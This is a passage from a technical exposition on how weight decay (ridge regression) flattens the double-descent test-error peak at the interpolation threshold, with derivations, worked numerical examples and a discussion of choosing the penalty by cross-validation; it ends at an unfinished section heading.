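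Advani and Saxe argue that the same gap helps large neural networks and reduces overfitting in models with more parameters than samples, even without early stopping.

Past the threshold, the excess risk includes both the variance and a bias of r²(1 − 1/γ), which grows with every added parameter because the samples cover a shrinking share of the directions. With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the excess risk falls to a minimum of 0.69 at γ = 1.81 and then climbs back towards 1, the risk of predicting zero. If r² is no larger than σ², the risk falls towards r² but never gets below it. In either case, the lowest risk occurs at a γ below the threshold when the inputs are isotropic and the model contains every relevant feature.

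A single peak at γ = 1 also depends on every sample varying in every direction. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) studies Gaussian data in which some samples have no variance along some directions. The gap can then close at several ratios, and the test error peaks at each. Huang, Ye and colleagues found extra peaks after enlarging a training set with randomly permuted copies of its samples, and two peaks after pooling real gene-expression data with synthetic samples.

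### Slow training at the same point

Small eigenvalues also slow gradient descent, as in Krogh and Hertz's noiseless model. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, who were studying training speed rather than test error, calculated how this delay depends on the number of samples. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum along direction i by 1 − ηs_i. The learning rate η can't be much larger than 1/s_max, where s_max is the largest eigenvalue, or the steps along the steepest direction overshoot. With η = 1/s_max, descent along the direction with the smallest positive eigenvalue, s_min, takes about s_max/s_min steps.

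Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue for 100 parameters is 34 with 200 samples, about 1,760 with 110, and 34 again with 50. It diverges at the threshold. Le Cun and colleagues multiplied this ratio by n/d, the number of samples per parameter, because each pass over a larger training set takes longer. The resulting learning time diverges at n = d, is shortest at 5.83 samples per parameter, and eventually rises in proportion to the number of samples. They called it surprising that learning is fastest at a particular training-set size.

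They tested the prediction by training a linear neuron with 100 inputs and counting the passes through the data needed to bring its training error within 0.001 of the minimum. Averaged over 20 trials, the count peaked at n = d, as predicted, and was lowest at between 4 and 5 samples per parameter, slightly below the theoretical value.

The labels in this experiment came from a second linear neuron and had no noise. Noisy labels would not change the speed of gradient descent, and the noise would do the most damage along the directions that take longest to fit.

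## What weight decay does to each eigenvalue

Weight decay adds the same amount, λ, to the curvature of the loss along every direction. This hardly matters where the curvature is already large, but along a nearly flat direction λ can be hundreds of times the original curvature. Any λ above zero therefore keeps the expected test error finite at the interpolation threshold.

### The same directions, each with more curvature

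The penalty (λ/2)|w|² has second derivative λ in every direction, so the Hessian of the penalised loss is S + λI. If v_i is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s_i, then

(S + λI)v_i = s_i v_i + λv_i = (s_i + λ)v_i

The vector v_i is therefore also an eigenvector of the new Hessian, with eigenvalue s_i + λ. Weight decay keeps the principal directions of the loss and increases its curvature by λ along each of them.

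When n = d = 100 and λ = 0.01, weight decay raises the largest eigenvalue from about 4 to about 4.01. In half of all training sets, the smallest eigenvalue is below 0.00003, and adding 0.01 makes it more than 300 times larger. Hastie (2020) introduces the method in *Ridge Regularization* as a remedy for a matrix XᵀX with eigenvalues at or near zero. If the only concern is the numerical trouble of inverting such a matrix, he suggests that adding about a thousandth of its largest eigenvalue is enough.

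### The error along one direction, with decay

The ridge solution satisfies (S + λI)ŵ = Xᵀy/n. Put y = Xw* + ε into it and subtract (S + λI)w* from both sides:

(S + λI)(ŵ − w*) = −λw* + Xᵀε/n

Without decay, the right-hand side held only the push from the label errors, Xᵀε/n. Weight decay adds −λw*, a pull towards zero. Write w*_i for the part of the true weights along v_i, and e_i for the weight error along it, as before. Then

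(s_i + λ)e_i = −λw*_i + (Xv_i)·ε/n

Dividing by s_i + λ splits the error into two parts:

- a bias of −λw*_i/(s_i + λ), which is the same for every draw of the label noise
- a random part with variance σ²s_i/(n(s_i + λ)²)

Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, derived the variance and squared bias summed over all directions, using a constant k equal to nλ. They showed that as the decay grows, the total variance steadily falls and the total squared bias steadily rises. For very small λ, the variance falls in proportion to λ, but the squared bias grows only in proportion to λ². They concluded that if S is invertible, some positive λ always gives a lower expected squared weight error than no decay. The best value depends on the noise and the true weights, which the person fitting the model doesn't know.

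Along a direction with eigenvalue s_i, weight decay multiplies the undecayed fit by s_i/(s_i + λ). With λ = 0.01, a direction with eigenvalue 1 keeps 99% of its fitted weight, one with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps half, and one with eigenvalue 0.0001 keeps 1%. The factor shrinks signal and noise alike, but it helps because the undecayed fit along a direction with a very small eigenvalue is usually almost all noise.

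### Why the divergence disappears

The noise variance along each direction is σ²/n times s/(s + λ)², and this factor has a maximum. Since

(s + λ)² − 4sλ = (s − λ)² ≥ 0

the factor never exceeds 1/(4λ), and it reaches that value only at s = λ. For eigenvalues well above λ it behaves like 1/s, as it does without decay. For eigenvalues well below λ it behaves like s/λ², which goes to zero with s. The push from the label noise keeps getting weaker as the eigenvalue shrinks, but the curvature that opposes it can't drop below λ.

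The bias is easier to bound. The ratio λ/(s_i + λ) is at most 1, so the bias along v_i is no larger than w*_i, and the squared biases sum to at most r². Label noise affects only the directions with positive eigenvalues, and there are at most min(n, d) of those. For isotropic inputs with unit variance, therefore,

excess risk ≤ r² + σ²·min(n, d)/(4nλ)

for every n and d. At the threshold and beyond it, the noise term in this bound is σ²/(4λ). The bound holds for each training set separately, averaged only over the label noise. Rare training sets therefore can't make the overall average diverge, whatever distribution the training inputs come from.

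The effect of a tiny λ on individual training sets shows how this works. Take n = d = 100, σ² = 0.2 and λ = 0.000001, and consider only the excess risk that the smallest eigenvalue contributes:

| Training set | Smallest eigenvalue | Contribution without decay | Contribution with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.00003 | 67 | 63 |
| One in ten | 0.000001 | 2,000 | 500 |
| One in a hundred | 0.00000001 | 200,000 | 20 |

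With weight decay, the contribution peaks at 500, for training sets whose smallest eigenvalue equals λ, and falls for rarer sets with a smaller one. The median set hardly benefits, and its excess risk is still more than 60 times that of predicting zero for every input. This λ therefore removes the divergence but leaves a very high peak.

The bound is also loose, because few eigenvalues lie close enough to λ to reach the maximum. The lecture notes *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (Loureiro, 2025) give exact large-size formulas and plot them for r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1. At γ = 1, the formulas give an excess risk of about 5.0 for λ = 0.0001 and 0.27 for λ = 0.1, while the bound gives 251 and 1.25. The excess risk at γ = 1 diverges only as λ goes to zero.

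The bound also can't be used to choose the best λ. It keeps falling as λ grows, so minimising it would make λ infinite, which sets every weight to zero.

### Correlated inputs and labels without noise

The argument carries over to inputs with any covariance matrix Σ, the counterpart of S for fresh inputs instead of training inputs. The variance of fresh inputs along v_i then multiplies the noise term for that direction. Over all d directions these variances add up to trace(Σ), the sum of the variances of the individual inputs. Since no factor s_i/(s_i + λ)² exceeds 1/(4λ), the total variance is at most

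σ²·trace(Σ)/(4nλ)

The bias is at most r² times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The number of parameters doesn't appear in either bound, so adding parameters can't make the bounds diverge as long as trace(Σ) and r² stay bounded.

*An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design* (Mourtada and Rosasco, 2022) proves another bound for inputs whose length never exceeds some R. This bound is also finite for every positive λ, and it improves as the number of samples grows, while the bias bound stays at r². Suppose every input is +1 or −1 at random, with r² = 1, σ² = 0.2 and λ = 0.01. With 100 samples per parameter, the theorem bounds the expected excess risk by 0.044, compared with 1.05 for the simple bound. At the threshold, the theorem gives 121 and the simple bound gives 6, so the simple bound is more useful near the peak.

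So far the label errors have been random, but the cap doesn't need that. Let ε be any column of label errors, whatever its source. The squared weight error that it causes along v_i is

s_i(u_i·ε)²/(n(s_i + λ)²)

where u_i is again Xv_i rescaled to length one. This is at most (u_i·ε)²/(4nλ). Because the u_i are perpendicular, the total over all directions is at most |ε|²/(4nλ), which is the mean squared label error divided by 4λ. Even label errors that line up exactly with the most damaging pattern stay within this limit.

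The cap therefore also applies to missing features and nonlinear relationships, which produce a peak even when the labels contain no noise. Dunmur (1994) used statistical physics in *Statistical Mechanics, Generalisation and Regularisation of Neural Network Models* to reach the related conclusion that weight decay can improve a linear network learning a nonlinear rule, for the same reason that it helps with noisy labels.

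### The two samples with λ = 0.01

In the two-sample example, the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the true weights are (1, 1), and a labelling mistake of 0.1 moves the exact fit to (0, 2). With λ = 0.01, the equations for the weights become

1.01w₁ + 1.05w₂ = 2.1

1.05w₁ + 1.115w₂ = 2.21

Their solution is about (0.89, 1.15). The squared weight error drops from 2 to 0.034, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the flat direction:

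| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue without decay | 2.104 | 0.0012 |
| Eigenvalue with decay | 2.114 | 0.0112 |
| Error from the wrong label, without decay | 0.035 | 1.414 |
| Error from the wrong label, with decay | 0.035 | 0.150 |
| Bias from the decay | −0.007 | 0.032 |
| Total error with decay | 0.028 | 0.182 |

Weight decay multiplies the small eigenvalue by 9.4, which divides the error from the wrong label by the same factor. For the input (1, −1), where the true value is 0, the prediction improves from −2 to −0.26. The training loss rises only from 0 to 0.00095.

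The bias is small here because the true weights (1, 1) lie almost entirely along the steep direction. If the true weights were (2, 0) and the second label were again too high by 0.1, the exact fit would be (1, 1), with a squared error of 2. The same decay gives about (0.97, 1.02), with a squared error of 2.09. It still divides the error from the wrong label by 9.4, but it also shrinks the large component of the true weights along the flat direction, which adds slightly more error than the noise did in the exact fit. The bias can't exceed the length of the true weights, however flat the direction becomes.

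### Extra samples

Ridge regression gives the same weights as ordinary least squares on the data set with d made-up samples added, one for each weight. The made-up sample for weight j has the value √(nλ) in input j, zeros in all the others, and the label 0. Its squared error is nλw_j², so together the made-up samples add nλ|w|² to the sum of squared errors. Dividing by 2n turns this into the penalty (λ/2)|w|². In the two-sample example, the made-up samples are (0.141, 0) and (0, 0.141), both with label 0.

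The enlarged data matrix has n + d rows and d columns, so it is never square. According to an exercise in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the matrix's columns are always linearly independent, so the ridge solution is always unique. The exercise also advises against using the enlarged matrix for computation when d is large.

How much the made-up samples help depends on their size. With n = 100 and λ = 0.01, each one has a single nonzero input of 1, about as large as a typical entry of a real sample, and acts as a measurement of one weight with the answer zero. With λ = 0.000001, that input is 0.01, and the enlarged matrix can be almost as close to singular as the original one, even though it still has twice as many rows as columns at the threshold.

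Hastie describes another version of this construction. It makes many copies of every training sample and adds independent random noise of variance λ to each input, leaving the labels unchanged. Least squares on the copies gives approximately the ridge solution, because the noise adds about λ to the variance of the inputs in every direction, including those in which the original samples barely vary. Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, likewise found that noise on the inputs during training acts on average as weight decay.

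### A prior on the weights

The made-up samples also have a statistical interpretation. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes them as artificial observations that encode a belief about the weights before any real data arrive. Suppose that this belief, the prior, treats each weight as an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance τ², and that the label noise is also Gaussian. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a weight vector given the training data is proportional to

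exp(−|Xw − y|²/(2σ²) − |w|²/(2τ²))

The most probable weights make the sum of the two penalties in the exponent as small as possible. Multiplying that sum by σ²/n turns it into the penalised loss with

λ = σ²/(nτ²)

so the ridge solution is the most probable weight vector. Since the distribution is Gaussian, it is also the average one. In the two-sample example, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 correspond to τ² = 0.5, or a typical weight of about 0.7.

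Under this prior, the posterior variance of the weights along v_i is σ²/(n(s_i + λ)). It can't exceed the prior variance τ² = σ²/(nλ). Without a prior, the least-squares variance is σ²/(n s_i), which can be arbitrarily large when s_i is small. Along a direction that the training data barely constrain, ridge regression returns a value close to the prior mean of zero.

Hoerl and Kennard pointed out the prior interpretation in 1970 and offered an alternative for readers who objected to treating the true weights as random. In this alternative, ridge regression gives the best fit to the training data among weight vectors up to a certain length. They observed that the weights can move far from the least-squares fit along flat directions without increasing the training error much, so it makes sense to move them in whichever direction shortens them. In the two-sample example, decay cuts the squared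 length of the weights from 4 to 2.1 and raises the training loss by only 0.00095.

### Krogh and Hertz's two papers

In a 1990 study of how training unfolds in a single linear neuron, Krogh and Hertz added a decay term to the learning equation and observed that, apart from the constant pull towards zero, it "just shifts the eigenvalue spectrum" by λ. This shift keeps the convergence time to at most 1/λ, even at the threshold, where it would otherwise be infinite. For 100 parameters and 110 samples, adding λ = 0.01 reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue from about 1,760 to about 315. At the threshold itself, the ratio falls from infinity to about 400.

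Weight decay also removes the error that random starting weights would otherwise leave in directions that the training samples don't span. The weights' components along those directions shrink exponentially at rate λ, and the final fit doesn't depend on the starting weights.

When training starts from zero on the error-free labels of the 1990 model, weight decay can only add bias. Krogh and Hertz analysed the divergence caused by noisy weight updates only for λ = 0, so they did not apply their eigenvalue shift to it.

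Update noise adds an error proportional to 1/s_i along the direction with eigenvalue s_i. Weight decay changes this to 1/(s_i + λ), which is at most 1/λ. Unlike label noise, update noise also disturbs the directions with zero eigenvalues, where the weights wander ever farther from their starting point unless decay pulls them back. Krogh and Hertz (1992) reported that weight decay damps this growing error.

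Their 1991 paper turned to label noise, which they described as learning from an unreliable teacher. In Krogh and Hertz's solution, the final error along each direction has the same two parts as above, a bias from the decay and a noise term, both divided by the eigenvalue plus λ. (They divided the matrix of input products by the number of inputs where S divides it by the number of samples, so their λ must be multiplied by γ to match the one used here.)

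How much decay helps against label noise depends on λ, and Krogh and Hertz derived the best value. They plotted the error against the ratio of samples to inputs for σ² = 0.2. Without decay, the error diverges when there are as many samples as inputs, but with the best λ it stays finite throughout.

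## How much weight decay flattens the peak

Any positive λ keeps the expected test error finite at the interpolation threshold, but the peak can still be very large, as the example with λ = 0.000001 showed. For isotropic inputs, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the height of the peak for every λ and the λ that makes it lowest. With that λ, the test error never rises as the number of samples grows, and a considerably smaller λ is enough to prevent the rise.

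### The height of the peak

Adding the squared bias and the variance along one direction gives an expected squared error of

(λ²(w*_i)² + σ²s_i/n)/(s_i + λ)²

Gaussian isotropic inputs have no preferred direction, so the eigenvectors of S point every way with equal probability, whatever the eigenvalues are. The squared component of the true weights along each eigenvector therefore averages r²/d for any fixed w*, and the expected error along direction i becomes

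(λ²r²/d + σ²s_i/n)/(s_i + λ)²

The excess risk is this quantity summed over all d directions and averaged over training sets. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this formula is exact for every n and d.

In a large system, the Marchenko–Pastur law supplies the averages. Let m(λ) be the average of 1/(s + λ) over all the eigenvalues, including any zeros. This is the earlier m(z) at z = −λ, so it satisfies

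γλm² + (1 − γ + λ)m − 1 = 0

The average of 1/(s + λ)² is minus the slope of m, and s/(s + λ)² equals 1/(s + λ) − λ/(s + λ)². The excess risk is therefore

−r²λ²m′(λ) + σ²γ(m(λ) + λm′(λ))

which is the limit that Hastie and colleagues prove for ridge regression. At the threshold, γ = 1, the quadratic equation reduces to m² + m = 1/λ, and

m(λ) = (−1 + √(1 + 4/λ))/2

With u as shorthand for √(1 + 4/λ), the excess risk at the threshold simplifies to

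r²/u + σ²(u − 1)²/(4u)

The first term is the bias and the second the variance. For r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, they come to:

| λ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk at n = d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 9.90 | 9.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 3.06 | 3.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.156 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.218 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

For small λ, u is about 2/√λ, and the excess risk is about

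σ²/(2√λ) + r²√λ/2

minus a constant σ²/2 that hardly matters while the peak is high. Cutting a high peak to a tenth of its height therefore takes about 100 times as much decay. The square root comes from the number of small eigenvalues. Decay of strength λ leaves a factor of about 1/λ on directions whose eigenvalues are close to λ, but only a share of about √λ of the eigenvalues is that small, and the product is about 1/√λ.

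How much decay does a model at the threshold need before it beats predicting zero for every input? Setting the formula equal to r² gives u = 1 + 4r²/σ², or

λ = σ⁴/(2r²(σ² + 2r²))

In the example this is 1/110, or about 0.009. The average eigenvalue is 1, so a decay of less than one per cent of the average curvature is enough to make a useless model better than no model.

These formulas apply to large systems and require λ to be well above the typical smallest eigenvalue, which is of order 1/n². With 100 samples and 100 parameters, they are reliable for λ = 0.001 and above but not for λ = 0.000001.

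### The best amount of decay

The table shows a minimum near λ = 0.2. To find it exactly, differentiate the expected error along one direction with respect to λ. The result is

2s_i(λr²/d − σ²/n)/(s_i + λ)³

For any positive eigenvalue, this is negative when λr²/d is below σ²/n and positive when it is above, so the error along the direction is lowest at

λ = γσ²/r²

The eigenvalue s_i affects how steeply the error in its direction changes with λ, but the same λ minimises the error in every direction with a positive eigenvalue. The error in directions with a zero eigenvalue doesn't depend on λ, so this λ also minimises the total error. At the threshold it equals σ²/r² (0.2 in the example), the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio.

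It may seem odd that flat and steep directions want the same decay, since label noise does so much more harm along the flat ones. But the same λ already shrinks them by very different amounts. Along direction i, the undecayed fit contains a signal of average squared size r²/d and noise of variance σ²/(n s_i). Multiplying the fit by some factor between 0 and 1 gives the lowest expected error when the factor is signal/(signal + noise), which works out as

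s_i/(s_i + γσ²/r²)

This is the factor that ridge regression applies when λ = γσ²/r². The noise and the ratio λ/s_i, which sets the shrinkage, both grow in proportion to 1/s_i.

The prior on the weights from the previous section gives the same best λ. Setting the prior variance τ² in λ = σ²/(nτ²) to the average squared true weight, r²/d, gives γσ²/r². This λ is also best when the true weights are fixed, because the random directions of the eigenvectors have the same effect as random weights. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) derives the best λ under two criteria, the worst-case error and the error averaged over a prior. For isotropic inputs with constant noise variance, its formula matches the one from Hastie and colleagues.

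Missing the best λ by a moderate factor raises the excess risk only slightly. At the threshold in the example, halving or doubling the best λ raises the risk from 0.36 to 0.38. A λ ten times too large gives 0.59, and one ten times too small gives 0.68. The difference between overshooting and undershooting grows with larger errors, because too much decay can never do worse than predicting zero, while too little brings back the peak.

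### The whole curve, with and without decay

With the best λ, the product λr²/d equals σ²/n, so the numerator of the error along direction i becomes (σ²/n)(λ + s_i). One factor cancels, and the expected error is

σ²/(n(s_i + λ))

which is also the posterior variance from the previous section. The excess risk R is then σ²γm(λ), and the equation for m turns into an equation for R:

R² + (r²(n/d − 1) + σ²)R − r²σ² = 0

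For r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, its positive solution and the earlier formulas without decay give:

| n/d | Excess risk without decay | With λ = 0.01 | With the best λ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The best λ is proportional to γ, so it falls steadily as the number of samples grows, with no special behavior at the threshold. The excess risk with the best λ also falls smoothly through n = d. The table's best decay lowers the excess risk at every ratio, not just near the peak. The reduction is about a tenth at n/d = 0.5 and a quarter at n/d = 2, where the fit looks fine even without decay.

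In the λ = 0.01 column, the excess risk no longer diverges, but it still has a hump. It rises from 0.69 when there are half as many samples as parameters to 0.95 when the numbers are equal, so doubling the data makes the model worse.

### Why an extra sample can't hurt at the best λ

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the expected test error with the best λ never rises when a sample is added, provided the inputs are isotropic Gaussian and the true relationship is linear. This holds for every n, d, noise level and true weight vector, without assuming that n or d is large.

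The proof starts from the expected error σ²/(n(s_i + λ)). Since nλ is dσ²/r² at the best λ, which doesn't involve n, the excess risk for a training set with given eigenvalues is the sum over all d directions of

σ²/(n s_i + dσ²/r²)

Only n s_i, the squared singular values of X, change when the training set grows. We still need to show that none of them can decrease.

For any unit vector v, |Xv|² is the sum of (x·v)² over the samples x, so adding a sample can't reduce it. The k-th largest squared singular value of X is the largest number c for which some k-dimensional subspace has |Xv|² ≥ c for all of its unit vectors. With the new sample, that subspace still meets the condition for the same c, so the k-th value can't fall. Nakkiran and colleagues get this step from the interlacing theorem for singular values.

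Each denominator n s_i + dσ²/r² therefore stays the same or grows, so each term stays the same or shrinks. This is true for any n samples and any added sample, so it is also true after averaging over all training sets of size n + 1. The noise in the new label doesn't affect the comparison, because the terms already average over the noise.

The argument fails without decay. Below n = d, a new sample turns a zero eigenvalue into a positive one, and if the new eigenvalue is tiny, the expected error along its direction rises far above its previous value of r²/d. With the best decay, a zero eigenvalue contributes σ²/(dσ²/r²) = r²/d to the expected error, which is the most any eigenvalue can contribute. Raising an eigenvalue from zero to a tiny positive value therefore reduces the error slightly.

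### How much decay removes the hump

The same comparison shows what goes wrong when λ is too small. Write t for the ratio of λ to its best value at the current n. If t is below one half, the expected error along a direction first rises as its eigenvalue grows from zero, reaches a maximum at s_i = λ(1 − 2t), and only then falls. The maximum is

1/(4t(1 − t))

times r²/d, the error along a direction that no sample covers. With λ = 0.01 at the threshold, t is 0.05, so a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.009 has 5.3 times the error of a direction about which the data contain no information at all. About 27% of the eigenvalues lie below 0.18, the point where this handicap ends. With λ = 0.001 the worst factor is 50.

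Well below the threshold, new samples create eigenvalues above this range, and the error falls. Near the threshold, many eigenvalues fall inside the range, and the error rises. Once n is well above d, even the smallest eigenvalue is above the range, and the error falls again. A fixed λ that is small compared with γσ²/r² therefore limits the error that each direction adds but does not eliminate it.

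When t is at least one half, the maximum disappears and the error along each direction can only fall as that direction's eigenvalue grows. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to prove that if nλ (simply λ in their scaling) stays fixed at its best value, dσ²/r², or any larger value, the expected test error never rises as samples are added. Their proof only needs nλ to be at least half the best value.

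Half the best λ is enough to remove the peak, but a smaller value can also work. The proof requires the error to fall in every direction, but the total can fall even if the error rises in a few. For large systems, *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) gives the values of λ and noise at the boundary between learning curves that always fall and those with a hump. For r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the large-size formula puts the boundary at nλ ≈ 0.029d, about a seventh of the best value. This fraction approaches a ninth as the noise weakens. The learning curve at the σ² = 0.2 boundary has no hump, but its excess risk at n = d is 0.58, compared with 0.36 at the best λ, so a learning curve that never rises can still come from badly chosen decay.

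On the other side of the boundary, the curve takes one of two shapes. In units where r² is 1, if σ² exceeds 1 + 2nλ/d, the curve climbs to a single maximum and then falls, because the labels are so noisy that even the first samples raise the error. Otherwise the error falls and then rises to its maximum, and *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* uses the name "double descent" only for this shape. The paper also notes that a λ large enough to flatten the peak may slow learning. In the example, λ = 2 gives an excess risk of 0.59 at the threshold, most of it bias, and a model with that much decay needs more data to reach the same error.

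### Larger models

A model can also cross the threshold by gaining features while the number of samples stays fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a matching theorem for a model that receives d random orthogonal combinations of p isotropic Gaussian inputs. With the best λ for each d, the expected test error never rises as d grows towards p.

Each direction inside the model has an average squared true weight of r²/p. The signal that the model misses raises the noise variance from σ² to

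σ_d² = σ² + r²(1 − d/p)

The best λ follows from the same minimisation as before, and is pσ_d²/(n r²). (The appendix of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of p/d here, because one step spreads the model's true weights over p directions instead of d. Their theorem still holds with the corrected value.) The expected test error is then σ_d² plus the average of a sum over the model's d directions, with terms

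1/(n s_i/σ_d² + p/r²)

Adding one feature lowers the noise variance σ_d² by r²/p, because the model captures one more direction of the signal. The existing squared singular values can't fall when X gains a column, and dividing them by a smaller σ_d² gives larger ratios, so none of the existing terms in the sum grows. The sum also gains one new term, but that term is at most r²/p, so it can't exceed the drop in σ_d².

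This covers the model of Belkin and colleagues, in which 40 samples and a random subset of 100 features produced an infinite error at d = 40. The large-size formula with the best decay gives:

| Features in the model (d) | Expected test error without decay | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| 40 | infinite | 0.92 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

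The best weight decay lowers test error a lot at 40 features but hardly at all at 100, where the model has no missing features and the remaining noise, σ² = 0.04, is small.

The theorem depends on the features entering in random order. If the most useful features in the example enter first, with squared weights that fall off as 1/j², the best weight decay gives a test error of about 0.11 at 14 features, 0.25 at 40 and 0.66 at 100. The peak at 40 is gone, but extra features still raise the test error because the late ones add more directions to estimate and hardly any signal.

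Hastie and colleagues plotted a case in between, where the signal missing from the model shrinks as a power of the number of features. With the best λ, the excess risk is lowest around γ = 1, and the minimum moves closer to 1 as the signal-to-noise ratio grows. The best model size with decay is therefore close to the worst size without it. They concluded that, in settings like this one, anyone who builds features and tunes the ridge penalty should aim for about as many features as samples.

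### Choosing λ from the data

The formula γσ²/r² depends on σ² and r², which are unknown in practice. For isotropic inputs with unit variance, the variance of the labels is r² + σ², so the sum is easy to estimate. Separating the two terms is hard, especially at the threshold n = d. The usual estimate of σ² is the average squared training error divided by 1 − γ, and at n = d the numerator and denominator are both zero.

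Cross-validation avoids the split by estimating the test error directly. The leave-one-out version removes one sample, fits the model to the rest, records the miss on the removed sample, and repeats this for every sample. The λ with the smallest average squared miss wins. For ridge regression, a shortcut makes the n refits unnecessary. Let H be the matrix that turns the labels into the model's predictions on the training samples, so that H_ii measures how strongly label i affects its own prediction. Then the miss on sample i when the model is fitted without it is

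(training error on sample i)/(1 − H_ii)

In the two-sample example, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), labels 2 and 2.2, and λ = 0.01, the training errors are −0.034 and 0.052, and the values of 1 − H_ii are 0.47 and 0.43. Dividing each training error by its 1 − H_ii gives leave-one-out errors of −0.072 and 0.121. Fitting each sample alone and predicting the other, with nλ still at 0.02, gives the same errors.

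Hastie and colleagues prove that this procedure works in large systems with isotropic inputs and true weights drawn at random with no preferred direction. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the leave-one-out error converges to the true test error, uniformly over any range of λ that starts above zero. If the range contains γσ²/r², the selected λ gives the same limiting excess risk as the best λ. The result includes γ = 1, so in a large enough system we can use cross-validation to find the decay that flattens the peak without knowing σ² or r². The same holds for generalised cross-validation, which replaces each H_ii with the average of all of them.

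The guarantee is about large systems, and the two-sample example shows why. In that example, the average squared miss in leave-one-out cross-validation is 0.0099 with λ = 0.01 and 0.0091 with no decay, so cross-validation selects no decay. Yet λ = 0.01 cuts the squared weight error from 2 to 0.034. Each leave-one-out fit has one sample and two weights, which puts it past the threshold, so it is not affected by the nearly flat direction that causes the large weight error when both samples are fit. With 100 samples and 100 parameters, removing one sample leaves the fit next to the threshold, where the nearly flat directions remain.

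Later work extends the result to other inputs but has less to offer about an undecayed fit at the threshold. Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, allow any input covariance whose eigenvalues stay between fixed positive bounds, and any fixed true weights of bounded length. Away from the threshold their range of λ includes zero and some negative values. Its lower limit is

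−(√γ − 1)² × (lower bound on the eigenvalues of the input covariance)

and the limit itself lies outside the range. At γ = 1 the limit is zero, so the theorem covers every positive λ but not λ = 0. The limit follows the lower edge of the nonzero eigenvalues of S, which touches zero at the threshold. Tew, Boley and Schmidt (2023), in *Bayes beats Cross Validation*, attach the same exception to the convergence of leave-one-out error over all λ from zero upwards.

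This gap does little harm when the labels are noisy, because the best λ at the threshold is σ²/r² and a search can leave out values near zero. It matters more when the noise is very weak and the best λ is close to zero. Patil and colleagues suspect that cross-validation may converge slowly in such cases.

In simulations near the threshold, ridge regression with λ chosen by cross-validation removed most of the test-error peak, though it came less close to the best λ at γ = 1.1 than at γ = 0.9. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, extends the guarantee to slightly nonlinear relationships, assuming γ is not 1. Shinkyu also ran 100 simulations at each of several ratios, with 100 samples, mildly correlated inputs, a signal variance of 10, and σ² = 1, which makes 1 the lowest possible test error. At γ = 0.9, the minimum-norm fit had an average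 test error of 11.7, while ridge regression had 1.41 with either form of cross-validation and 1.40 with the best λ for each run. At γ = 1.1, the minimum-norm fit had 11.0 and the best λ 1.39, but leave-one-out gave 1.50 and generalised cross-validation 1.53.

Cross-validation removed nearly all of the peak in both cases, though the gap between its error and that of the best λ was much wider at γ = 1.1. Shinkyu's list of candidates included zero and slightly negative values. If cross-validation selected such a value in one or two of the 100 runs, giving an error around 11, that would be enough to produce the gap, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

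Tew and colleagues raise the separate problem that, with a finite number of samples, the leave-one-out error can have several local minima as a function of λ, some of them almost as bad as the worst λ. A search that moves downhill from a starting value may stop at one of these, so the usual practice is to try a grid of candidates. Their alternative treats λ and σ² as unknowns with prior distributions and estimates them together with the weights by expectation maximisation, an iterative method. In their tests, the fits were as good as those from leave-one-out, or better when most inputs were zero, and usually took much less time.

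They prove that, for large enough n, this method has only one solution outside a small region of extremely strong decay. But the condition depends on the smallest eigenvalue of S, so the theorem guarantees little at the threshold. With 100 samples, 100 parameters and a typical smallest eigenvalue of 0.00003, it rules out competing solutions only for λ below about 0.000008, which is far below any useful value. The method may still work at useful values, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

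A third option is to estimate the noise and the weights roughly and then compute λ from them. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, start with a ridge fit, whose decay keeps the noise estimate from becoming 0/0 when d is close to n. If d is at least n, they instead estimate the noise by two-fold cross-validation, fitting the model to each half of the data and predicting the other half. They then iterate towards the λ that minimises the expected error at the training inputs, using the estimated weight along each eigenvector instead of assuming r²/d for all of them.

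The iteration provably converges when the noise is weak enough. In tests on synthetic data with correlated inputs, the resulting λ was close to the best λ for fresh inputs too, across a wide range of ratios d/n and noise levels. When d/n and the noise were high, it also did better than an estimate of γσ²/r², the formula for isotropic inputs.

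## Correlated inputs and uneven noise

The exact formulas so far assume isotropic inputs, but real features are usually correlated, and some combinations of them vary much more than others. For correlated inputs, the test error depends on a single number κ, the effective ridge, which is the total regularisation applied to the average fit. It can be large even when λ is zero.

As before, Σ is the covariance matrix of fresh inputs. η_j is the variance of the inputs along the j-th principal direction of Σ, and w*_j is the true weight along that direction.

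### The effective ridge

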